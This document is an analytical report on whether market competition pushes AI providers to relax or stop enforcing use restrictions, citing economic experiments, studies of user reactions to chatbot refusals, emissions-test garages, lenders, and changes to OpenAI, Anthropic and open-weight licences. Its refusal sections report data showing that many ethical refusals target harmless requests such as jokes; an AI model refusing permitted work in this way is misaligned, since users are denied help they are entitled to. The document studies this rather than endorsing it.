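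In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, trades cancelled donations of measles vaccines to UNICEF. In one version, each person could trade a single unit. In another, each could trade three, but the whole market was scaled up to match, so one person's abstaining still reduced the total traded. In the last, any one trader could supply the entire market, so abstaining achieved nothing. The researchers then looked at who tried to make the worst trades, which brought the trader a tiny gain and did comparatively large harm.

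| What each person could trade | Share attempting the worst trades |
|---|---|
| One unit | 16% |
| Three units, in a market scaled up to match | 32% |
| Enough to supply the whole market | 83% |

Trading in the last version was statistically indistinguishable from what people who cared nothing about the vaccines would have done, even though participants considered trading in it about as wrong as trading in the other versions.

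Harmful trading was just as heavy when Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar, middling moral preferences, which suggests that it wasn't caused by a few callous traders taking over the market. Participants also traded more if they were shown information from earlier sessions suggesting that many others would trade.

An inference host selling a popular open-weight model is in much the same position as a replaceable trader. If it turns away a scammer, the scammer can go to another host or download the model. The host's owner may disapprove of fraud and still see no point in losing the sale.

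The excuse is sometimes correct. In an earlier example, an owner valued preventing harm at $3 per customer and paid $2.50 to do it. If half of the people the provider refused did the same harm through a rival, the restriction would prevent only $1.50 worth of harm per customer. That is less than it costs, so an owner who cared only about results would drop it. A restriction on something that only one or two developers' models can do is much easier to defend, because refusing still prevents harm.

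### Whether buyers notice the terms

Buyers can reward only terms they know about. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service included a clause giving up the user's first-born child as payment, and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Three quarters of participants skipped the privacy policy. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed the clauses.

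This fits the click data on software licences, which hardly any shoppers opened. The result may somewhat exaggerate the problem, because people risk little by joining a free social network for a study and might read a contract more carefully if they were paying for it.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested simpler privacy notices on people who were about to answer intimate questions. Some participants saw a notice rewritten according to recommended practice, and others saw a warning label. Neither version made much difference to what people understood or how much they were willing to reveal. If that carries over to AI, a clear, one-page acceptable use policy would probably not create an informed minority large enough to discipline providers.

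Users of AI models can also learn about a restriction without reading the usage policy, because they notice when the model declines a request.

### How people rate refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate answers to requests that a model might treat as risky. They gave each participant an innocent or malicious reason for asking. For example, someone requesting classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full help.

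Participants preferred full help whatever the reason, and the reason made almost no difference to their ratings. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes users will appreciate justified refusals. But the participants were role-playing, and they faced no real victim and paid nothing for the service.

Giving general information without usable details, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, was the least unpopular way to withhold information. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, so it could considerably lower the commercial cost of a restriction. However, in their version the answer does not indicate that anything has been left out. Anthropic had to apologise to customers for hidden limits on Fable 5, so a provider that relied on this method might annoy customers less at first but lose their trust later.

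Explaining refusals also helps, but only partly. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. Explanations raised satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale. Even with explanations, average satisfaction across all responses was slightly lower than in a group that saw no refusals.

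### How people vote and what they do next

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website, come closer to a real choice than survey ratings, which are only stated preferences. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, sorted the answers in 49,938 of these contests with a classifier that was right about 88% of the time. The classifier separated ethical refusals from refusals where the model lacked the information or ability to answer.

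Ethical refusals won 8% of their contests, compared with 36% for ordinary answers, and only 4% when they faced an ordinary answer. Refusals on technical grounds won 16% overall, so voters seem to mind ethical refusals more than technical ones. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still helped won 27% of their contests against ordinary answers.

An ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, after Pasch adjusted for the models involved and the length of the answers. But only 2.7% of the answers were ethical refusals, so they would lower the overall win rate of a model with a typical refusal rate by about one percentage point.

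Much of that penalty was also avoidable. A moderation tool flagged as sensitive only 30% of the requests that drew an ethical refusal, and many of the rest were about things like jokes or cheating in a video game. Voters were a little more forgiving when the tool had flagged the request, with refusals winning 11% of contests instead of 7%. A provider could therefore recover a good deal of goodwill by refusing fewer harmless requests while keeping its ban on dangerous ones.

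The votes can't show whether anyone values a restriction on other people, because every voter who saw a refusal was the person being refused. Someone who would like a provider to turn away fraudsters never sees those refusals and so can't vote for them.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people did after a refusal instead of how they voted. Because language models are partly random, the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Comparing users who were refused with users who were answered shows the effect of the refusal itself. Kireyev made this comparison in public logs covering 15 models, measuring whether the user sent another message.

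In seven of the 13 cases where the data allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance that a user would continue by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the version released in January 2024, the drop was 9.8 points. Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate the effect of refusals. Users refused by an open model called Koala were 21 points less likely to continue, but the refusal accounted for only about 3 of those points, because most of these users had asked the sort of question after which people tend to leave anyway.

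The loss from a refusal also depended on who was asking. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in a general sample of conversations and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. In a similar risky sample for the older GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. People intent on a forbidden use may be the least likely to leave when refused, at least at first.

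This is the best behavioural evidence of the group, but leaving a conversation is a much smaller step than cancelling a subscription. The logs come from free sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models are now two or three years old.

### From votes to market shares

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how refusal policies affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger shares than open-source models, but they refused more often. Their stricter policies let the weaker open-source models compete for risky requests.

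The stricter seller loses little. Kireyev and Vitorino also found that forcing every model to follow the same policy could increase market concentration in favour of proprietary models. If so, strict providers have a commercial reason to support a law that binds everyone, and small open-source developers have a reason to oppose it. But the study's market shares are based on votes at a free website, so they don't reflect price, which is the main advantage of many open models.

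### Companies as buyers

All of these participants were choosing for themselves, whereas a business buying access to a model chooses on behalf of others. It is unclear whether this makes buyers more or less likely to reward protective terms. A bank's lawyers read the contract, and the bank may want a supplier that won't embarrass it. It also deals with that supplier for years, so it has time to notice lax enforcement and leave. On the other hand, a purchasing manager who picks a cheaper, laxer supplier is spending the company's money and can share the blame with a committee, so they may feel much less of the moral discomfort that made some students turn down 20 francs.

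Publicity could change the result for consumers as well. People switched chatbot apps in March 2026, when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put a restriction in the news that few of them would have looked up. A direct test would offer business customers the same model with and without a particular restriction, at different prices, and record which they bought and whether they renewed. That would measure the share of customers who leave, which the experiments here measure only indirectly.

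## Statistical studies of contract terms and of sellers who must refuse customers

Researchers have also studied real markets, where sellers compete for years and customers spend their own money. Some studies compared the contracts that sellers write under strong and weak competition. Others looked at sellers who must refuse some customers, such as garages that test cars for pollution and lenders that reject loan applications. These sellers more closely resemble an AI provider enforcing an acceptable use policy, because some of their customers want what the rules forbid.

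### Software licences under strong and weak competition

Lawyers argued for decades, with little data, about Kessler's claim that market power produces harsh terms. Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, tested the claim on 647 software licences from many segments of the industry. She measured market power by how concentrated each segment was and by each company's market share. Companies in concentrated segments offered buyers about the same terms as companies in crowded ones, and terms also differed little between companies with large and small market shares.

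American courts have often assumed that sellers with market power impose less fair terms. They can refuse to enforce a term they find unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, and a seller's monopoly counts towards that finding. Marotta-Wurgler cites a 1984 South Dakota case in which the court held one of Northwestern Bell's terms unconscionable because the buyer had nowhere else to shop. Her results suggest that a software company's market share is a poor guide to whether its licence is fair.

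According to an earlier draft of *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, software prices responded strongly to competition, but licence terms did not.

One possible explanation is that sellers with market power offered decent terms because buyers will pay for a term they value above its cost. Another is that buyers ignored the terms, so no seller gained by improving them, however many rivals it had. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether buyers read licences.

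### How few shoppers open the licence

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen measured this with a panel of American households that had agreed to let a program record every web page they opened. An early version of the study followed 45,091 households on the sites of 66 software companies in January 2007. The version published in 2014 covered 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies.

Many people visit a software company's site to find a manual or a patch, so the researchers tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed at least two pages, someone who viewed at least five, and someone who began to check out. They counted anyone who kept the licence open for more than a second as a reader, which probably overstates the number of readers. Even so, only one or two shoppers in 1,000 were readers under each definition, and most of those read only a small part of the licence.

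Shoppers were more likely to open the licence when the software was free or came from a small company, and older and richer shoppers looked more often. People seem to check a little more when they have reason to worry, though very few check at all.

Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a seller to add one term in the buyer's favour, a promise of maintenance and support. They found that the seller would do better to lose every shopper who reads the contract than to offer the term. They thought this would probably still be true if ten to a hundred times as many shoppers read contracts, up to about a fifth of all shoppers.

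The worked example gives a similar answer for AI. Suppose 0.2% of customers would leave if a provider dropped a use restriction, and the provider's margin is $6 per customer. Keeping those customers justifies spending about 1.2 cents per customer on enforcement, but the example assumed that monitoring costs $1.

In NYU Law Magazine's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler said that displaying contracts more prominently had not significantly increased readership. She had also compared more than 500 software contracts and found that those shown to buyers only after payment were no worse than those available beforehand. If many buyers had been reading the visible contracts, sellers should have been able to put worse terms in the hidden ones.

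Between 2003 and 2010, 39% of a sample of 264 consumer software licences materially changed at least one term, and some changed as many as fourteen. The average licence became more favourable to the seller and several hundred words longer, and remained about as hard to read as a scientific journal article. Terms became more common as courts increasingly enforced them and rarer as courts turned against them, so sellers apparently responded more to courts than to shoppers.

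The informed-minority argument therefore largely fails for consumer software, because too few buyers read the terms to be worth competing for. The drift towards terms that favour sellers is less of a threat to use restrictions than it sounds, because these restrictions also favour the seller by giving it the right to cut a customer off. Companies that add such rights year after year have little reason to delete one. The wording of an acceptable use policy is probably fairly safe from competition because hardly anyone chooses a provider based on it, but that doesn't tell us whether the provider will enforce the policy.

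### What else might restrain a seller

Almost all of the 647 software licences were harsher than the rules that apply when a contract is silent, but not all went as far as the law allowed, so something held some sellers back. Bakos and colleagues did not conclude that the licences were bad for buyers.

The cause could have been reputation, the risk of a lawsuit, or repeat customers who learned the terms from experience. A seller can also write harsh terms and then waive them for customers with reasonable complaints, so the licence looks worse than the treatment most people receive.

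Shoppers can also join the informed minority by learning about contract terms from reviewers and journalists. One journalist who reads a bad clause can warn thousands of people, who then have no need to open the licence. Bakos and colleagues accepted that word of mouth could make their count of informed shoppers too low.

Large buyers might also influence standard terms. Among the companies that charged for software, the median price of the main product was $64, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Large business customers of AI providers do have lawyers, but private terms can satisfy them while the standard form stays the same.

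These replies are more convincing for terms that hurt the buyer than for restrictions that protect strangers. A reviewer of an AI model is probably at least as likely to complain about too many refusals as about lax policing of misuse. The press is the most promising of the three, because a scandal over misuse makes news even if no customer suffered.

### Garages that have to fail their customers

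New York State licenses private garages to check cars' emissions systems. Owners of polluting cars want them to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the transaction. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million computerised tests by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

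New York State fixes the price of a car test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't win customers by charging less. Most garages also do repairs, which are worth far more to them than the tests. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $2,200 a year to service and repair a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, with a gross margin of about half. About 42% of cars came back to the same garage the following year. If owners who return for the test also bring their repairs, a rough calculation suggests that failing one Jeep costs the garage an expected $50 or so over the next year, more than the test fee. Failing a car can also bring in repair work, but the owner is free to take it to another garage.

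Bennett and colleagues found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year. About 7,000 of every 100,000 cars fail, and one more rival turns about 90 of those failures into passes, or a little over 1%. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

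Competition made the strictest garages in particular less common. Of the garages that never had a rival nearby, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of garages that had one at some point.

### Checking that competition is the cause

Garages cluster in cities, where cars or mechanics may differ from those elsewhere, so a link between the number of rivals and pass rates does not prove that competition is responsible. Bennett and colleagues identified several cases where competition should have little or no effect.

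Police departments, universities and utilities run garages that test only their own vehicles, so they have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these 442 fleet garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Among garages with no other garage nearby, the pass rate was also 4.3 percentage points lower at fleet garages than at public ones, after the same adjustments. Fleet vehicles may get heavier use, but leniency by public garages toward their customers would also produce this gap.

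Bennett and colleagues also compared cars for which the test rules made cheating easier or harder. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's computer memory, but this resets indicators that show whether the car has completed its self-checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 may take the test with two indicators unset, while newer cars may have only one, which makes the trick harder to use on them. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had no effect on the newer ones. This pattern is hard to explain without cheating, and it suggests that competition had its effect where cheating was easier.

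Owners of luxury cars were less likely to change garages when they had other options nearby, and competition made no clear difference to whether their cars passed. Garages seem to have been lenient with the customers they were most likely to lose.

Each extra rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. Bennett and colleagues describe entrants as leading the race to the bottom, but their own figures suggest this was true only in crowded areas. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was about one percentage point lower than an established one's, and it would have been higher only where the new garage had five or more rivals.

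Competition from nearby garages explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed. A garage with no competitor nearby still has a reason to please customers, who can drive further. Official checks did not stop the cheating. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, which, together with complaints, led the state to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109.

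Bennett and colleagues mention two similar findings from other markets. When a third agency began rating bonds, ratings went up, which pleased the companies paying for them. Liver transplant centres that faced more competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list.

### Mortgage lenders facing new rivals

Subprime mortgages, which go to people with weak or short credit histories, grew from 9% of new American mortgages in 2000 to 20% in 2006. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, used records of more than 50 million mortgage applications from those years to study refusal rates. They compared each of 379 metropolitan areas with itself over time, so permanent differences between cities can't explain the results. They also adjusted for house prices, incomes, unemployment and the number of applications.

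Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that when newcomers' share of subprime applications in an area rose by ten percentage points, the denial rate of subprime lenders already there, which averaged 51%, fell by about 1.5 points. In the prime market, the same rise went with a fall of only about 0.2 points, barely distinguishable from zero. They concluded that smaller local lenders had cut their standards to keep up with national ones, which could borrow more cheaply.

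Dell'Ariccia and colleagues' design is weaker than the one Bennett and colleagues used for garages, because lenders choose which areas to enter and might prefer places where standards are already slipping. They found almost no correlation between entry and the existing lenders' earlier denial rates, which is some reassurance. But they did not have applicants' credit scores, so a change in who applied could account for part of the fall.

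When Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) published the study in a journal, they shifted the emphasis to growth in demand for loans. They reported that lenders in fast-growing areas gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. Competition from new lenders probably loosened standards too, but the size of that effect is less certain than it is for emissions tests.

Lenders were also selling more of their loans to other institutions, and denial rates were lower in areas where lenders sold a larger share within a year. A lender that sells a loan can pass on the losses from careless lending that it would bear if it kept the loan. An AI provider that serves a fraudster is more like a lender that sells its loans, because most of the loss falls on the fraudster's victims.

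*Bank Competition and Information Production* discusses research suggesting that competition lowers the value of a bank's franchise, so the bank has less to lose from risky loans, and can weaken its incentive to learn about its borrowers. An AI provider with thin margins might cut back on identity checks for the same reasons.

### Loan covenants

A covenant is a condition on a loan, such as a limit on further borrowing. Covenants resemble use restrictions more closely than mortgage denials do, because the customer gets the product but must accept limits on what it does afterwards.

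Lian studied corporate loans from 1995 to 2010 in the doctoral dissertation *Essays on Corporate Borrowing*. Where local banks faced more competition, borrowers paid lower interest margins and got fewer and looser covenants. Companies with weaker credit ratings gained the most.

This correlation has another possible explanation. *Competition and loan contracting* reports that lenders loosen covenants when the borrower faces more competition in its own market, because a tight covenant might stop the borrower from responding to a rival. Places with many banks may also have many competing businesses, so it is hard to tell whether competition among banks or among borrowers is responsible.

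Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri (2022), in *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?*, had a better test. In 2014, American regulators clarified their guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies, restricting banks from offering loans with few covenants. Shadow banks, which are lenders outside bank regulation, could still offer them.

Banks then demanded more covenants. The borrowers that minded covenants least stayed with the banks and got better terms in other respects, including lower interest rates. Weaker borrowers moved to shadow banks, the most marginal ones dropped out of the market, and the banks lost market share.

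In the AI market, strict developers resemble the banks, and hosts of open-weight models resemble the shadow banks. The result supports Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that a strict seller can keep many of its customers by charging less. It also shows the limit of a rule that covers only some sellers, since the tighter covenants stopped some risky borrowing but part of it moved to lenders the rule didn't cover.

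Covenants protect the lender's own money, while a ban on misuse protects strangers. If competition can lead lenders to give up covenants, it may more easily lead an AI provider to give up such a ban. Looser covenants do not necessarily mean that anyone behaved badly, because a loose covenant at a higher interest rate may be a fair bargain for both sides.

### Terms that few read and refusals that customers feel

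Competition had little effect on software licences but a measurable effect on car inspections and loans. The most likely reason is that drivers know immediately when their car fails and loan applicants know when a bank refuses them, while a licence term matters only if something goes wrong after the customer has paid.

Marotta-Wurgler compared segments of the software industry that may differ in ways other than competition. Her sample of 647 licences was also much smaller than the 28 million emissions tests that Bennett and colleagues studied. They found that one more rival changed the outcome of fewer than one test in 1,000, an effect they could detect only because they had so many tests. An effect that small would be undetectable in her sample. It is safer to conclude that competition had no large effect on licence terms than that it had none.

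An acceptable use policy is like a software licence in that customers rarely read it, and like an emissions test in that the seller must refuse some customers. This suggests that under competition providers may keep the text but refuse less often.

The pressure also comes mostly from one side, because customers notice a refusal but rarely notice that a provider has stopped checking.

### How far the comparison with AI reaches

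The three markets differ from AI, and from each other, in ways that affect how strong the pressure on a strict seller is.

| | Emissions tests | Subprime mortgages | Corporate loans | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a strict seller cut its price to keep customers? | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Who sets the rule? | The state | Mostly the lender | The lender, with guidance from bank regulators | Mostly the provider |
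| Who loses if a seller relaxes it? | People who breathe the air | The lender, or whoever buys the loan | The lender | Often strangers |

New York's garages are probably an extreme case because their prices are fixed, and Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts looser standards when prices are fixed. Bennett and colleagues compared garages on either side of the line between the $27 and $11 zones and found no clear difference in the effect of competition. But the state fixed both prices, so this doesn't show what would happen if garages could set their own.

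Other differences suggest that AI providers may face more pressure than garages. A provider that stops monitoring saves computing on every request, whereas a mechanic who passes a dirty car does at least as much work as one who fails it. Many garages broke the law and risked their licences by passing dirty cars, but an AI provider that relaxes its own rule often breaks no law. Nearby rivals also affected garages' pass rates more than distant ones did, and a customer who buys AI models through a marketplace can switch to a rival by changing a setting.

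Yet an AI provider refuses a smaller share of its customers' requests. About 7% of cars failed and about half of subprime applicants were unsuccessful, while Pasch classified only 2.7% of the answers in the Chatbot Arena votes as ethical refusals. The pressure also varies between restrictions. Almost no paying customer wants to design a weapon, so a ban on weapons design loses a provider few sales directly and more through false alarms, as with Anthropic's biology classifier. A ban on something that many customers want, such as erotica, is more like failing a car.

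Bennett and colleagues' evidence probably applies best to small inference hosts, especially new ones, which need customers quickly and have less reputation to lose than a large developer.

Competition does not worsen every kind of conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates, and the researchers concluded that competition deters corporate misconduct. This is compatible with the emissions result because customers gain nothing when a worker gets hurt, and the injury costs the employer money, so a careful employer doesn't lose sales to a careless one. But a garage that enforces emissions rules loses customers who want them broken.

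Use restrictions include both kinds of rule. A provider that stops criminals from taking over other customers' accounts is protecting its own business, and competition may well encourage that. But when it stops a paying customer from tracking people without their consent, it is in the same position as the garage, refusing what its customer wants.

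## How model providers' policies and licences have changed since 2021

Since 2021, OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their acceptable use policies several times while the number of rivals grew, and many developers of open-weight models have chosen licences with no use restrictions. This record only partly fits the idea that acceptable use policies behave like software licences, in which case competition should have left their wording mostly unchanged.

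### The policies in 2024

The best baseline is Klyman's survey, which lists 127 distinct use restrictions across the policies of 30 developers. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute's, which covers the Falcon models made in the United Arab Emirates, had six.

Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each named in 26 policies. Only nine policies named political content and only seven named weapons, but these figures exaggerate the gaps because all 30 developers banned illegal content in general. More developers, 22 of the 30, protected themselves from competition. Six banned customers from training other models on the developer's outputs, and another 16 banned them from building a competing service.

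Open-weight developers had slightly more restrictions than closed ones, an average of 24.5 against 20, although they are the least able to enforce them. Klyman suggested that developers may have less to lose from a ban they can't enforce against individual users. Many open-weight developers had also copied a standard licence. A long list of restrictions is therefore poor evidence that a provider is strict.

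### OpenAI's move from approval to monitoring

In 2021, developers needed OpenAI's approval for applications built on its models. According to its changelog, OpenAI set detailed case-by-case requirements and ruled out tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. In October 2022, it let developers proceed without waiting for a decision. Two weeks later, and three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

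OpenAI's decision to stop reviewing applications by hand was probably the biggest loosening in the company's history, and it removed a safety condition rather than an entry on the list of banned uses. Competition is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI had few serious rivals in 2022. Scale is a more likely one, because staff can't review applications by hand for a service about to gain millions of customers. But OpenAI would have found the review hard to bring back once other companies offered instant access.

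OpenAI described its next big rewrite, in January 2024, as making the policy clearer and giving more guidance on each service. In its changelog, it left out the most important change, which was deleting a line that banned "military and warfare" uses. Klyman cites press reports that OpenAI did this to make partnerships with militaries easier. OpenAI kept its ban on weapons development, so the change allowed the large amount of military work that doesn't involve weapons, such as logistics and paperwork.

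In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate rules with one policy for all its products. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* observed that the new rule on professional advice mirrored revisions Anthropic had announced that August. So providers can copy a rival's precautions as well as undercut them, although both companies may have been following the same state laws.

The version of OpenAI's policy in force since 20 November 2026 is stricter than the 2025 text in some places. The 2025 text banned automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review. The new one covers "actions", including transactions and submissions, which matters because models can now carry out tasks as well as advise on them. The policy now also includes OpenAI's approval requirement for national security and police work.

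The longest addition concerns competitors. OpenAI had long restricted training competing models on its outputs, but the new wording also covers writing training tasks, scoring another model's answers, and selecting training data. It applies even to a contractor who does this work for someone else and never trains a model. Customers may still use OpenAI's models for research and benchmarking.

Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now also need prior approval. This helps OpenAI check that marketplaces aren't letting banned users back in, and gives it a veto over the businesses that make it easiest for customers to switch to a competitor. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the training rules as a clarification of existing restrictions and gives no reason for the rule on resellers.

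### Anthropic's changing rules on politics

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its rule on political uses. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from political campaigning and lobbying. In June 2024 Anthropic extended the ban to everyone and added advocacy of any political "issue or position". A student who asked Claude for an essay in favour of a carbon tax was then arguably breaking the rules.

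In September 2025, Anthropic relaxed its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content, saying users had found that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. It kept its bans on deception, disrupting elections and targeting voters.

The last of these was removed from the version that took effect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two texts and found that the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" was gone. A campaign can now use Claude to write different messages for different voters, as long as it breaks no other rule. Anthropic still forbids tracking people's online activities without their consent, so a campaign that built its voter profiles that way could still break the policy.

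The new policy took effect nine days after the US midterm elections, when campaigns had just stopped spending, so the timing doesn't fit well with a bid for campaign money.

In the same revision, Anthropic added a section on deceptive campaigns. It bans fake reviews, networks of supposedly independent websites, and planting misleading pages for search engines and AI systems to use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Rules scattered across several sections already banned most of this.

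Journalists described the revision differently. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic was tightening its election policy, while Rijo emphasised the end of the targeting ban. Both descriptions are accurate, so how a policy change is coded depends heavily on which clause one looks at.

### Anthropic's rules for businesses

Anthropic has relaxed its rules on lawful but disreputable businesses, which could be paying customers. Its 2023 policy banned sports betting and multi-level marketing, in which sellers earn money by recruiting other sellers. By 2024 Anthropic had dropped the gambling ban but added one on payday loans. The current policy names none of the three, though it still bans pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection.

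Anthropic also changed its approach to decisions about individuals. In 2023 it prohibited automated decisions on credit, jobs and housing. By June 2024 it listed these uses as high-risk and allowed them with human review and disclosure. This may be less of a change than it looks, since a decision that a person reviews is arguably not automated. In September 2025 Anthropic said the requirements applied to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 version of the list replaces seven broad categories with eleven detailed ones and drops automated journalism.

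The clearest new restriction covers physical machines. If Claude controls a warehouse robot that could hit someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the robot and stop it at any time. The robot must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must limit the robot's speed and force. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

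Anthropic has also given itself more freedom to act. Rijo noticed that it used to promise consequences if it "learned" of a violation and now needs only to "suspect" one. The new text softens this a little by adding warnings to the list of penalties, although the 2023 policy also included them.

### Licences for open-weight models

Developers who publish their weights have to put any use restrictions in the licence. Some use a Responsible AI Licence, a template that permits general use but lists forbidden purposes. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that such licences covered a sizable minority of projects on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The licences for Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and BigScience's models had similar clauses on harassment and defamation. Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi families used open-source licences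 without such clauses.

A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT, the two most popular open-source licences, gives up all restrictions on its use. Chae and colleagues explain that the standard definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of use, so a licence that bans surveillance or weapons work doesn't qualify. Of the 500 most-downloaded models they examined in January 2026, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT.

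Several model families have moved towards permissive licences. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 with a list of forbidden uses, but released R1 a month later under the MIT licence. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a brief usage policy.

Alibaba's change was different because it mainly removed protections for its own business. In 2024 its Qwen-VL model had a custom licence that restricted companies with over 100 million users and banned training on its outputs, but Klyman listed it among the models without an acceptable use policy. By January 2026 most Qwen models used Apache 2.0.

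Meta also gave up some protection in July 2024, when it began to let customers use Llama 3.1's outputs to train other models. Klyman thought this was perhaps an effort to gain market share. Meta kept its list of forbidden uses and a clause requiring customers to cover its legal costs if their use of the model led to a claim.

Google also kept use restrictions in the Gemma licence it was using in 2025, but adapted versions of the models were often released without them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how licences changed when people adapted one Hugging Face model to make another. Google required anyone who passed on an adapted Gemma model to include the original agreement, which bans sexual chatbots among other things. When the licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such a ban. Many of these changes probably broke Google's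 terms, but a company that later downloaded the adapted model would see only the permissive licence.

Klyman suggested, plausibly, that developers who want many commercial users may choose permissive licences because a cautious legal team could recommend a model without use restrictions. Here the informed minority of customers who read the terms weakens restrictions. A household buying a $64 program does not read the licence, whereas a company building a product on Gemma probably employs someone to read it. That person may not object to a ban on harassment and still prefer to avoid an unusual contract.

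The evidence for a steady trend is weaker than these examples suggest. In 2024 Klyman cited research showing that open-weight developers were increasingly adopting licences with standard use restrictions. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025), in data that run to May 2026, found that Apache and MIT licences dominated among models for software work. The studies sampled different models at different times, so they can't show how much of the change came from developers switching licences rather than from the success of families such as Qwen that already had permissive ones.

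### Closed and open versions of the same company

Some developers restrict how customers use their paid service but not how people use the models they download. In 2024 Mistral listed 38 prohibited uses in its terms of service, but released its Mixtral model under the Apache 2.0 licence. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 under the same licence. A customer who disliked one of Mistral's rules could run Mixtral on another company's computers.

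Changes in Google's rules for its closed models are harder to trace. Davidson and colleagues could find only a general policy for generative AI and none specific to Gemini. Klyman reported that nine start-ups explicitly banned political campaigning in 2024, while Google, Meta and Amazon did not. When Anthropic later relaxed its rules on campaigning, it moved closer to what its largest competitors already allowed.

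### Coding the changes

The table classifies the main changes by whether they let customers do more, let them do less, or protect the provider's own business. If a provider relaxed a rule that protected its business, the table counts the change as looser.

| When | Provider | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2022 | OpenAI | Ended approval and registration of applications | Looser |
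| Jan 2024 | OpenAI | Deleted the ban on military and warfare uses | Looser |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the ban on campaigning to all users | Stricter |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allowed credit, hiring and housing uses with human review | Looser |
| July 2024 | Meta | Allowed training on Llama 3.1's outputs | Looser |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | Released R1 without use restrictions | Looser |
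| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the ban on political content | Looser |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Added a section on hacking and malware | Stricter |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Limited high-risk rules to consumer-facing uses | Looser |
| By Jan 2026 | Alibaba | Moved most Qwen models to Apache 2.0 | Looser |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the ban on personalised vote targeting | Looser |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Took automated journalism off the high-risk list | Looser |
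| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Added rules on deceptive campaigns and physical machines | Stricter |
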